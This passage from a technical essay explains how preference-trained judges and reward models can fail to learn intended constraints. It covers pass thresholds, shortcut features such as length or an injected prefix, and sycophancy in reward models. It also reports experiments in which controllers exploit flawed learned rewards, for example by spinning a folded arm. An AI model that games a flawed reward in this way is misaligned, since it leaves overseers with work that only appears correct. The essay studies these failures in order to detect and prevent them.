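Here *y*<sub>w</sub> is the more harmful response, *s* is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one, and σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. The first term is the ordinary pairwise loss. The other two penalize assigning a positive cost to a safe response or a negative cost to an unsafe one.

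Dai and colleagues treat each safety label as one more comparison, against a virtual response that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Every unsafe response counts as more harmful than the virtual one, and every safe response as less harmful. Nobody has to write the virtual response, because only its cost enters the formula.

With the safety labels, adding the same constant to both costs in a pair changes the loss. If a safe response has a cost of −1 and an unsafe one has a cost of 1, the two label terms add up to about 0.63. Adding 2 to both costs leaves the pairwise term unchanged, but the sum of the label terms rises to 1.36 because the safe response is now on the wrong side of zero. Zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe for every prompt in the training data.

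On test data from the three rounds of training, the cost models correctly classified 85% to 96% of responses as safe or unsafe, and correctly ordered 74% to 76% of pairs. The pairs were probably harder because many compare two safe responses or two unsafe ones. Training with a plain safety classifier as the cost signal reduced harm much less, so the comparisons also helped. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same combined loss to models that process images, with a factor that weights the safety labels.

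Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. A prompt with *k* responses has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons but only *k* labels. If five safe responses all start with a cost of zero, four comparisons push up the cost of the least safe one, each with a gradient of 0.5, while its label pushes the cost down with a gradient of 0.5. The cost rises above zero, so the model classifies the response as unsafe only because the other four are safer.

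This objection is weaker against the loss that Dai and colleagues actually give, in which every pair includes the labels of both responses. The label of the least safe response therefore appears four times, which balances its four comparisons at the start of training. Both kinds of label can also be satisfied together, since costs of −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1 put all five responses in order and below zero. The objection applies if each label counts only once and training stops early or keeps the scores small.

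Pandit and colleagues also found that the Safe RLHF cost model rejected many safe responses. They used the Safe RLHF model to generate responses to 1,000 prompts from their own test set, then had people check whether the accepted responses were safe. The cost model accepted 94, of which 86 were safe. Their replacement, a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, with no pairs, accepted 786, of which 714 were safe. The cost model therefore rejected at least 628 safe responses. A misplaced zero point would explain part of this, but not all of it. If the cost model had ranked the responses well, the 94 it scored as safest should have included almost no unsafe ones, but the unsafe share was about the same as among the 786. The replacement also had an advantage, because the same team curated its training data and the test set.

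A newer way to learn a threshold is to let people reject every response. Rho and Lee add an "outside option" to the choices, so that a labeller can take one of the responses or none. The score then has a fixed meaning:

$$R(x,y) = \log\frac{P(\text{choose } y)}{P(\text{choose the outside option})}.$$

If labellers choose a notice over rejecting it 88% of the time, it scores about 2. On any prompt, a positive score means the notice is acceptable to the labellers, and a negative score means it isn't. If they would accept a notice with a charming health claim, it gets a positive score, so the shop would have to instruct them to reject every notice that breaks a constraint.

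### The size of a gap

Because the rubric always gives the same pair the same label, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss on a correctly ordered pair. The labels therefore don't determine how large the gap should be. The benefit of widening it shrinks quickly, since the loss is 0.13 at a gap of 2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10.

The size of the gap between two scores depends on when training stops and how strongly the developer penalizes large scores. If the scores can move freely and training follows the gradient, the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of training time, so a run ten times as long adds about 2.3. A penalty on large scores stops this growth. With a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the two squared scores, the gap for a single pair settles at about 3.4, and with 0.1 it settles at about 1.6. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), a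 robotics paper, uses this kind of penalty with a weight of 0.01 and trains for 60 passes through the data. Other settings would have produced different gaps from the same preferences.

More elaborate methods also keep the gap finite without learning its size from the labels. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the drift of predicted probabilities towards 1 as a failure of Bradley–Terry training and adds a regulariser that guarantees a finite optimum. Raheja and Pochhi's survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) covers Identity Preference Optimization, which trains the responding model directly and replaces the usual loss with the squared distance from a target gap of 1. If we apply that target to the scores of three notices that break 0, 1 and 2 constraints, the three gaps can't all be 1, since the largest is the sum of the other two. The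 best compromise is 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3. These numbers come from the target and from which pairs the data compare, not from the severity of the violations, so a one-word overrun would widen the gap as much as a dangerous medical claim.

The order of responses is enough for ranking them but not for rewarding them, because reinforcement learning maximizes an average score over many responses. Suppose a bold writing style produces a charming compliant notice half the time and a health claim the other half, while a plain style always produces a dull compliant notice. The labels put the charming notice first, the dull one second and the health claim last. Scores of 11, 0 and −10 fit those labels, as do scores of 9, 0 and −10. The plain style averages 0 under both sets, but the bold style averages 0.5 under the first and −0.5 under the second. The model therefore learns the bold style from one judge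 and the plain style from the other, even though both judges have the same pair accuracy. Knox and colleagues use an example with these numbers to prove that noiseless preferences may not determine the best policy.

Their proof implies, surprisingly, that labellers' mistakes can provide information that error-free labels don't. If people err at the rates the Bradley–Terry model predicts, they err more often when two responses are close, so the error rates reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between responses.

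Developers can collect information about preference strength separately. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons from strong to weak preference, using signals such as how quickly a person chose or how many annotators agreed. Because some people choose faster than others, the method compares response times only within groups, such as one annotator's decisions. On synthetic data, it needed 61% to 83% of the pairs to match ordinary Bradley–Terry training. However, speed seems a poor guide to the severity of a violation, since a person may spot a missing price faster than a subtle health claim. If the judge is meant to follow *f*, the shop would do better to score the severity of each violation and train on those scores.

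A tie is the only pairwise label that fixes the size of a difference, since it sets it to zero. The standard Bradley–Terry model has no label for ties, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the model's limitations. Extensions of the model allow them. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) adds an "About Equal" answer and a parameter for the smallest difference people can perceive, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) brings ties to the training of language models. Labelling two compliant notices as tied would stop the judge from rewarding differences that *f* ignores. But two failing notices could also be tied, so ties alone don't set a pass mark.

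### Which constraint failed

An overlong notice and a notice with a health claim each break one constraint. If the judge gives both −1, the shop can't tell from the score which problem to fix. In principle, a single score could identify the violations. If the judge subtracted 1 point for breaking A, 2 for breaking B and 4 for breaking C, each of the eight possible combinations of violations would have its own total. But any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order would fit the preference labels equally well, so nobody could decode the scores without examples whose violations are already known.

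Safe RLHF lost detail in the same way. Annotators considered 14 categories of harm, but the cost model learned only from the overall verdict and the harmlessness ranking. Its score can't show which kind of harm a response involved, such as violence or a privacy violation. A generative judge writes out its reasons, but training that rewards only the final choice doesn't check them.

This does not affect ranking or a simple accept-or-reject verdict. It matters when a person has to fix a response or appeal a rejection, and when a developer wants to change the reward for one constraint without retraining the judge. The remedy is a label for each constraint and a separate output for each label.

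Asking separate questions may also produce better labels. When Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers for one overall preference, the workers agreed with each other 61.7% of the time. When asked about helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. In quality checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the combined ones.

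### Conflicts that the rubric does not settle

When a rubric lists criteria without ranking or weighting them, some pairs have no correct label, unlike the pairs discussed so far. For example, one notice might break only the word limit and another only the ban on health claims. Which notice is better depends on how much each constraint matters, which the rubric doesn't specify.

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how language-model judges handle such pairs. They use "silent value completion" to mean naming a winner without stating the extra assumption that the choice requires. The tasks were short, such as addition and unit conversion, and each response passed or failed on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and use of a required word. Of the 4,200 pairs, 2,566 had a Pareto-dominant response, meaning one that was better on at least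 one criterion and worse on none. Another 289 had identical results, and the remaining 1,345 were conflicts, in which each response was better on at least one criterion.

In the main test, the prompt listed, for each criterion, whether the two responses were the same or which one had the advantage, so the judges didn't have to read any responses. The prompt also included the decision rule, Pareto dominance, and instructions to answer "underdetermined" for every conflict. The rule expressly banned invented weights, priorities and majority votes.

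Six open-weight models, running without extended reasoning, got every pair right when one response dominated or the two were equal. On conflicts, where each response was better on some criteria, they named a winner anyway in 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B) of cases. When the researchers swapped the positions of the two responses, GLM-4-9B chose the same position both times in 766 conflicts, so much of its behaviour was position bias. Across all six models, the judges chose the same response in both orders 577 times, and they always chose the one that won on more criteria, applying the majority rule that the prompt forbade.

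Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem when the prompt gave a clear rule. Three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on a complete set of possible conflicts. GPT-6.1-sol, the strongest judge in the study, read actual responses and did not name a winner in any of 400 presentations of conflicts under the explicit rule. When the prompt left the trade-offs open, it named a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those it stated no assumption to justify the choice. The output format changed along with the instruction, so the rule's wording may not explain the whole difference.

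Even with the explicit rule, the judge has to score each criterion correctly. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-sol on 23 pairs of open-ended responses in which four human raters all saw the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The model still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations. It followed the rule each time, but it scored the criteria differently from the humans, which made one response look better overall.

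These judges were prompted, not trained on the pairs, so the results bear on the labels such models would produce for training a judge. An ordinary preference dataset doesn't distinguish an invented winner from any other label. If the labeller applies a majority rule, a notice with a health claim beats one that is overlong and omits the price, whether or not the shop agrees. A judge trained on unlimited labels of this kind learns the majority rule perfectly. If the labeller skips such pairs, the judge's ranking of them depends on how it generalizes from the rest.

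This gap does limited harm to a judge meant to follow *f*. When two responses conflict on constraints, each breaks one that the other meets, so both fail *f*. The gap therefore doesn't affect accepting or rejecting responses, and it doesn't affect ranking as long as one candidate passes. If every candidate fails, ranking returns the response whose violation the labeller minded least, and a reward steers the model towards that violation. Conflicts between a constraint and quality do more harm, because a compliant response can lose to a better one that breaks the constraint.

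The remedy is to write down the priorities before labelling. Pan and colleagues tried a partial version on 30,425 human comparisons with four criteria, restricting each criterion's weight to between 0.20 and 0.40. A response wins if it scores higher under every permitted set of weights. This settled 80.5% of comparisons, against 78.0% for Pareto dominance alone. The result contradicted the person's overall choice in 3.9% of the newly settled pairs, compared with 0.9% of the pairs that dominance had already settled. A declared rule makes labels consistent and open to inspection, but it can still be wrong. Their method also covers only weighted sums. For an absolute ban on health claims, the shop would need a strict order, such as comparing failing notices on C first, then B, then A.

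### Groups that no comparison links

Even unlimited pairs don't help if none of them connect one group of responses to the rest, because each unconnected group keeps its own free offset. This happened in the shop that never compared compliant with non-compliant notices. The pass-mark problem has the same cause on a larger scale, because training pairs never compare responses to different prompts. The virtual response in Safe RLHF and the outside option of Rho and Lee both work by linking every response to one common reference.

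Some methods create separate groups on purpose. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains coding agents, sorts an agent's attempts at a task by outcome and fits Bradley–Terry scores within each outcome group. It also re-centres the scores, so a score of 0.5 in one group can't be compared with 0.5 in another. This is harmless if the system keeps the outcome label and uses the scores only to grade attempts within a group.

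Without comparisons that link compliant notices to non-compliant ones, all three jobs are at risk. The number of links the shop needs depends on whether the labels are noisy or deterministic. If they are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, repeated comparisons of one compliant and one non-compliant notice would determine the offset between the groups. If they are deterministic, comparing that pair shows only which of the two is better. The most useful link is then between the worst compliant notice and the best non-compliant one, since the order of all the others follows from it.

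### Which extra label closes which gap

| What the pairs leave open | Jobs it damages | Extra label that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| The pass mark | Accepting or rejecting; rewarding, if the judge scores steps in tasks of varying length | Pass or fail for each response, or a choice to reject all of them |
| The size of a gap | Rewarding | A stated severity for each violation; ties where *f* sees no difference |
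| Which constraint failed | None directly, but repairs, appeals and changes to the reward for one constraint | Pass or fail for each constraint |
| The winner of an unsettled conflict | Ranking when every candidate fails; rewarding | An explicit priority rule, with "undetermined" as an allowed label until there is one |
| The order of groups that no comparison links | All three | Comparisons across the groups, or pass-or-fail labels in each |

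Pass-or-fail labels for each constraint resolve most of the ambiguities in this table, and a shop that labels pairs by running *f* already has them. Checking two notices against A, B and C produces six answers. Reducing these to "the first notice is better" discards nearly all of that information, and no amount of training on the resulting pairs restores it. If people compare the notices directly, the shop has to ask them for the extra answers, but someone who has just read two 60-word notices can say in a few more seconds whether each one makes a health claim.

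Comparisons can be derived from absolute labels, but not the reverse. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that if a model's individual scores are close to the true ones, its predicted preference probabilities are too. The converse fails because of *b*(*x*). In the refund-letter example, the judge got every comparison right, but its scores didn't separate good letters from bad ones unless you knew which prompt each letter answered.

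## How a judge can score well without learning the constraint

A real shop has perhaps only a few thousand pairs, and the process that produced them will have given the compliant notices other features in common. A judge can use one of these features as a shortcut, because it correlates with the label in the training data even though it is not the constraint.

A judge can easily learn to use length instead of C, the ban on health claims. A notice often breaks C because it has an extra sentence such as "It settles the stomach", so the compliant notice tends to be shorter. Suppose it is shorter in 95% of the shop's pairs. A judge that always prefers the shorter notice gets 95% of the training pairs right, and also 95% of the held-out pairs, because they come from the same source. But it gets every pair wrong where the compliant notice is longer. If a new copywriter makes health claims in three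 words, so that the compliant notice is longer half the time, the judge's accuracy falls to 50%.

An accuracy of 97% on the original held-out pairs would be only slightly more reassuring. Length alone is enough to judge 95 of every 100 pairs correctly. If the judge gets all of those right, it gets only 2 of the other 5, which is worse than guessing. A test set of 200 pairs contains only about 10 that length gets wrong, too few to measure the judge's accuracy on them well.

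Training favours the constraint over length, but only weakly. A judge that uses only length does best with a score gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, which gives an average loss of 0.20. A judge that follows the constraint can bring the loss close to zero, but this advantage depends entirely on the one pair in twenty where the compliant notice isn't shorter. A large network can also memorize those exceptions, which lowers the training loss without teaching it anything about health claims. If the compliant notice were shorter in every pair, the two rules would fit the labels equally well.

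Collecting more pairs from the same source adds exceptions but does not increase their share of the data. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), a robotics paper, increased the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000. Ordinary preference-trained judges improved slightly and then plateaued, which the paper attributes to the extra samples reinforcing the same spurious features.

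Causal accounts describe the problem more generally. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide what a judge extracts from a response into causal factors, which determine the true reward, and non-causal ones, such as length. Standard training lets both influence the score, but a robust judge's score would depend only on the causal factors. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call a feature spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. They note that preference data alone cannot fully separate spurious features from relevant ones. Separating them requires stronger assumptions or extra information, such as the true labels or the results of changing one feature at a time. A team with a working *f* can obtain both the labels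 and these results.

### Experiments with a known rule

It's hard to show that a judge has learned the wrong rule unless someone can write down the right one. The clearest demonstrations therefore come from artificial tasks, and the best known predates current language-model judges. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used simulated robots whose true reward was a known formula. In separate tasks, a robot arm reached for a target, fed a person with a spoon, and scratched an itch.

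The researchers started with a controller trained on the true reward and replaced a share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones, which gave them attempts of widely varying quality. They used the true reward to label every pair of attempts, up to 52,326 pairs per task, and trained a small neural network on the labels. They tested the network on 1,770 pairs from new attempts. They then trained one controller on the learned score and another on the true reward.

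| Task | Pair accuracy on new attempts | Success when trained on the learned score | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failing controllers received higher learned scores than the successful ones (about 45 versus about 3 in the reaching task), so poor optimization doesn't explain the failures.

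Some of the network's inputs were distractors, which had no effect on the true reward. These were the joint angles, the target's coordinates and joint speed, whereas the reward for reaching depends only on effort and the distance from fingertip to target. Good attempts happened to involve slightly faster joints, so the network learned to score faster movement slightly higher, and the controller trained on its score folded the arm and spun it. Removing the distractors made the controller much better, although test accuracy rose only slightly.

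In the feeding task, the shortcut came from a relevant feature, so deleting irrelevant inputs can't fix it. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth. Since most attempts approached from the front, the network instead learned to reward a smaller *signed* difference, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and goes behind the head. A judge could make a similar mistake with the shop's word limit. The rule "fewer words is better" agrees with the limit on every pair where one notice has at most 60 words and the other has more, but it would be backwards for a prompt that asked for at least 100 words.

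Increasing the training data from 780 to 52,326 preference pairs raised success at feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but success at scratching rose only from zero to 1.3%. In a simpler task, where a simulated animal earns reward mainly for running forwards, the learned score was roughly aligned with the true one.

These networks were small and had no pretraining. The controllers also sought out situations unlike the training data, which matters most when a judge supplies the reward. The experiments therefore show that a judge can be 97% accurate and still have learned the wrong rule, but not how often this happens with text.

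Absolute labels solved several problems in the previous section, but a judge trained on them can still score well without learning the constraint. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a network directly on the true rewards in a small grid world, where an agent earned 1 for covering a goal square and 0 otherwise. Covering the goal also hid it from view, and the network learned to output 1 when no goal was visible. When the researchers erased the goal from the image, the output was close to 1 although the agent had not reached it. When they added a second goal and left the agent on the first, the output was close to 0. Agents trained on the network's output still did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a version with two goals. But if an object in the grid had removed the goals, the network would have rewarded the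 agent for going to that object.

The same thing can happen with a pretrained language model. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) trained judges based on Gemma-2b, a small 2024 model, to pick the odd one out from five foods. For a judge trained on desserts, each list had four desserts and one item from another category (fruits, sauces, vegetables or snacks), and the label ranked the odd item above the other four. The judge could therefore fit every label by learning to choose the item that isn't a dessert, without learning to choose the item that differs from the rest.

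The researchers then tested each judge on lists built around another category, such as four fruits and a sauce. Across the 20 combinations of training and test category, the judges picked the right item 31.8% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. Wu and Choudhury conclude that the judges had probably learned "not the source category".

The numbers better fit a looser version of that rule, in which the judge picks whichever item is *least like* the category it was trained on. A judge that strictly applied "not a dessert" to four fruits and another item would never pick the odd item when it was a dessert, and would have to guess in the other lists, where none of the five items is a dessert. It would be right 15% of the time if each category supplied the odd item equally often. A judge using the looser rule would do better when the training and test categories are similar,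 because the odd item then stands out. Judges trained on vegetables scored 70.8% on fruits, while those trained on fruits scored 9.1% on snacks, where the odd item is often more fruit-like than the rest. Average accuracy rose to 55.9% when the researchers also gave the judges unlabelled lists from the new category and trained them to represent both categories alike. The labels were the same, so the original failure was not inevitable for this model.

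### Shortcuts in language reward models

Yang and colleagues added a shortcut to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data by putting the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" on 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained reward models on the altered data. In the test data, the prefix appeared in 30% of both chosen and rejected responses. A standard reward model scored 59.2%, compared with 70.6% for one trained and tested on the original data.

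If the prefix was added to each response independently, a judge could get 80% of the training pairs right with a shortcut: prefer the response that has the prefix, and guess when both or neither do. The standard model, which judged content, got only 70.6% on the original test. If the trained judge followed the prefix when only one response had it, and otherwise judged content as well as the standard model, its test accuracy would be about 62%, close to the 59.2% that the researchers measured. They had also trained the underlying language model to write the prefix, which may have made the shortcut easier to learn.

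The paper's method splits the judge's internal representation into two parts. It computes the score from one part and trains the other to contain no information about the label. That judge lost only 1.7 points, so the training method can reduce reliance on a shortcut even when the labels encourage that reliance.

The shortcuts in widely used judges come from ordinary data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, so they could tell a shortcut from a reasonable preference. For each school mathematics problem, they collected a correct solution of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a padded correct one of about 477. A judge that scores solutions by correctness should prefer the short and padded correct solutions to the incorrect one equally often.

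Length affected the choices of all five models. An older DeBERTa-based model performed at chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but often picked the correct solution when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias: padding the correct solution made them more likely to prefer the incorrect one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this can overcorrect. The shop could make the same mistake by adding so many long compliant notices that length starts to predict compliance.

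The models also penalized hedging. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average, and all five models preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer.

A slight imbalance in the labels can become a strong preference in the judge. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a popular training set. When only one response used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then wrote pairs with the same content, one as a list and one as prose, and preference models chose the list 89.5% of the time. People also tended to prefer the lists in these pairs, so the higher rate was not simply an exaggeration of human preference. The models differed from people more clearly on jargon. When only one response used jargon, annotators chose it just 54.4% of the time,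 but on the rewritten pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

This is partly because a judge always picks the response with the higher score. In Bradley–Terry terms, a 65.5% preference for lists corresponds to a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points. If two responses differ only in having a list, a judge with that bonus picks the list every time. A bonus this size also matters for constraints, since even an ideal judge may score the best failing notice and a dull compliant one less than 0.1 apart.

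Held-out benchmarks can contain the same shortcuts as training data. *UNMASK* (2026) searched *RewardBench 2* for surface features that distinguish chosen from rejected responses. It found length and formatting in the part that tests whether a response stays on topic, and section headings in the part on factual accuracy. In the safety part, apologetic refusals identified the label with a precision of 1.00, so a judge that recognized only that wording would score well on those items.

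It's also hard to know when a shortcut is gone. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on removing shortcuts from preference-trained models. None reported enough evidence that its method removed the shortcut without shifting the judge's reliance to a related feature or making its scores worse overall. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) shows how an artificial dataset can help. Each response has core features and spurious features, and only its underlying quality affects the label. The spurious features can be correlated with quality directly or with the core features, and the experimenter can reverse each correlation separately. The paper also creates ties by replacing a response's spurious features and keeping its core features the same. For the shop, this would mean labelling a compliant notice and a longer compliant version as equal.

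### When the constraint is hard to compute

Even with perfectly balanced data, a judge may fail because checking the constraint takes more computation than the judge performs. Yang and colleagues describe the usual scalar judge as a language model with one linear layer on top. The model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, and the linear layer turns those into a score. The text passes through the same number of layers whether the response has 6 words or 600, and the judge can't write down intermediate results. An explicit check can count the words one at a time, and a generative judge can number them as it writes.

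A 60-word limit shows why a judge might not learn the constraint. Language models combine information across a text with attention, which takes weighted averages. Suppose a network counts words by averaging a marker that is 1 for the first word and 0 for the rest. The average is 1/60 for a 60-word notice and 1/61 for a 61-word notice, a difference of less than 0.0003. To enforce the limit, later layers must turn that difference into a large drop in score, without a similar drop between 59 and 60 words. Networks have other ways to count, so a scalar judge might still learn the limit. But a score that declines smoothly with length is much easier to produce, and it gets most pairs right. Language models also process text as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, so the length most directly available to them is only roughly proportional to the word count.

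Exact matching and parsing are also difficult for a judge. It may miss one wrong digit in a required product code because it represents the correct and incorrect codes almost identically. Checking a nested data format means tracking which brackets are still open, and deep nesting may need more successive steps than the network has layers.

Su and colleagues' observation that GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts is relevant here, although GPT-4.1 could have counted in writing and usually didn't. Yang and colleagues' mathematics results are another hint. Their standard reward model ordered 75.5% of pairs correctly on GSM8K, a set of school problems, but only 60.8% on GSM-Hard, which has the same problems with larger and less common numbers. Unfamiliar data alone probably doesn't explain the drop, since the model scored 89% to 92% on three other sets of word problems it hadn't trained on.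 However, large numbers can also make a correct answer look implausible, so the extra arithmetic may be only part of the difficulty.

The scratching task in the study by Tien and colleagues separates the two causes better. To succeed, the robot had to touch the right spot, move far enough from the previous point of contact and limit its force. The network had all the information it needed to check these conditions. The researchers tried adding data, enlarging the network, using perfect labels and removing distractors, but the resulting controllers still failed. Performance improved drastically when they added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that simple correlations involving a few variables kept the network from learning the more complicated rule. If so, a feature that is hard to compute may also make shortcuts more likely.

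The shop can run the same test by adding the word count to the judge's input. If the judge then enforces the limit, it had trouble counting, but if it still prefers the shorter of two compliant notices, the problem is in its training data. To supply the count, though, the shop must do nearly all the work of checking constraint A.

Missing information has a similar effect. In a version of the feeding task where the learned score couldn't take the food into account, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% because the robot spilled the food and still brought the spoon to the mouth. A judge that reads only the first part of a long response can't catch a constraint violation in the last paragraph.

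### What pretraining contributes

The problem may be less severe for language models than in the robot experiments, where the networks started with no knowledge. A language model can already recognize many health claims, so it could learn the intended rule more easily than an accidental one.

Some evidence suggests that a judge can score well without learning the constraint. Wu and Choudhury trained judges on ten labelled pairs from a safety dataset, and the judges ordered 84.5% of about 7,500 other pairs correctly. Ten pairs can't teach a network what unsafe advice is, so the judges must have relied on concepts they already had. It's less clear that the concept they used was safety. A judge trained on all the labels scored 99.9%, which suggests that the two kinds of response were easy to tell apart, possibly by refusal wording like that in *RewardBench 2*.

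Fein and colleagues reduced some biases without retraining. They found the direction in a judge's internal representation that separates padded solutions from concise ones, and removed it. This narrowed the gap between padded and concise solutions without reducing accuracy on the concise ones, which suggests that these judges represented correctness and length at least partly separately.

The same study also contains the strongest evidence against relying on pretraining. The researchers kept only questions for which a judge gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The judges sided with the user between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time, even though they could identify the correct answer without the suggestion. Removing a single direction did not fix this, because it also made the judges less likely to agree with users who were right. A larger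 base model helped. Of two judges from the same training pipeline, the one with 0.6 billion parameters sided with the wrong suggestion 43.1% of the time, and the one with 8 billion did so 23.7% of the time.

Pretraining also makes shortcuts easier to learn, because concepts such as "not a dessert", "agrees with the user" and "sounds confident" appear many times in a language model's training data. For constraint C, the judge could learn "mentions the body" or "uses a medical word" instead of "makes a health claim", since all three are equally common. To make the health-claim rule more likely, the shop needs pairs that the rules would rank differently, such as "no miracle cures, just good tea" labelled as better than "your stomach will thank you".

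## Testing agreement on held-out cases

The theory and the shortcut experiments give reasons to doubt a judge, but a shop that can run *f* on a few thousand notices can measure how often the judge agrees with it. A sound test has six steps:

1. Decide which job the judge will do and what error rates are tolerable.
2. Audit the reference, meaning *f* or the people who label in its place.
3. Decide how the test cases will differ from the training data.
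4. Collect enough cases, and in particular enough violations.
5. Set the judge's cutoff on data that the test does not use.
6. Report the errors separately for each constraint.

### The job and its error rates

For ranking, each test case is a set of candidates that includes at least one passing response, and the shop counts how often a passing response comes first. For accepting or rejecting, each case is a single response, and the shop measures two error rates. The false-pass rate is the share of *f*'s rejections that the judge accepts. The false-fail rate is the share of *f*'s passes that the judge rejects. The shop might tolerate a false-pass rate of 1% and a false-fail rate of 10%, and it should write these limits down before seeing any results. If the judge supplies rewards, the shop can use a fixed test set to rule it out but not to approve it, because training changes the responses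 being judged.

Many evaluations report raw agreement instead, which is the share of cases where the judge and the reference give the same verdict. This misleads when violations are rare. If 2% of notices break a constraint, a judge that passes everything agrees with *f* 98% of the time, with a false-pass rate of 100%. Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

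Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the two gave their verdicts independently at their actual pass rates. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. For the judge that passes everything, *p*<sub>o</sub> and *p*<sub>e</sub> are both 0.98, so kappa is 0.

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, provides a real case. Language models wrote research proposals under constraints such as budget caps and minimum sample sizes. Code checked the constraints that contained a testable number, and a prompted language model judged the same constraints. On 2,981 pairs of a proposal and a constraint, the two agreed 96.3% of the time, but kappa was only 0.16. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

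| | Code: constraint met | Code: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: constraint met | 2,861 | 4 |
| Judge: not met | 105 | 11 |

The code flagged only 0.5% of the pairs, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with it 99.5% of the time, more often than the actual judge did. Raw agreement can also misrank constraints by how well the judge checks them. It was higher for limits on duration (98.0%) than for budgets (89.6%), but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was much lower for durations (0.11) than for budgets (0.61). This judge had not trained on preference pairs, but raw agreement has the same problems for one that had.

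### Checking the reference

The table doesn't show whether the judge or the code was wrong in the 105 cases where only the judge flagged a problem. When Kruthof compared the code with human labels on 172 pairs, kappa was again 0.16. Human raters also flagged more problems than the judge did, marking 61 of 486 constraint items as stretched or violated, compared with 26 for the judge. Some of those 105 disagreements are therefore probably the code's mistakes, and counting them all as false fails would probably overcount the judge's errors.

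Even a small error rate in *f* matters when violations are rare. Suppose 2% of notices break a constraint and *f* wrongly rejects 1% of the compliant ones. About a third of *f*'s rejections are then mistakes. A perfect judge would accept the wrongly rejected notices, so its false-pass rate on the test would be 33%.

Code that checks simple constraints can have much larger problems. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, used only code to score 15 models on 36 types of constraint, such as word counts and forbidden letters. The models had to put their answers between tags, and the code extracted the text after the first tag. When a model quoted the instruction before answering, the code scored the wrong text. An audit found that this bug affected at least 7,581 scored rows, across all types of constraint.

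The audit also found that the sentence-splitting function treated tables and bullet lists as prose. A faulty parser for logic puzzles caused 1,051 false failures, and fixing it would raise one model's pass rate on those puzzles from 15% to 59%. Vasileva fixed these three problems and rescored the responses. The code still can't parse some list formats, which accounts for about 27% of the sampled failures on an ordering task.

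An earlier audit of 55,962 reported failures, on a smaller version of the benchmark, found 5,733 discrepancies. The most common cause was a note added to the answer. For example, a response would avoid the letter "j" and then end with a note saying it had avoided "j". Whether the note breaks the constraint depends on whether it counts as part of the response, so the shop has to settle such questions before calling either verdict an error.

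Checking only the failures would miss responses that wrongly passed. Vasileva found that 82.4% of the responses that passed a requirement for code blocks contained empty blocks. The shop should therefore have a person read a sample of *f*'s passes and a sample of its failures for each constraint. A second programmer can also write the checks again from the written rules. Differences between the two versions reveal bugs, but not misreadings that both programmers share.

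This audit has to come before the comparison with the judge. If the shop looks for errors in *f* only where the judge disagrees, every correction to *f* increases agreement, while cases where both are wrong go unnoticed. If disagreements later prompt a review, the shop should also review a random sample of agreements. The judge and the reference should read the same text. In Kruthof's study, the judge saw each proposal's closing claims about its own compliance, which the researcher had removed from the version for human raters. That may explain part of the difference between the judge and the raters.

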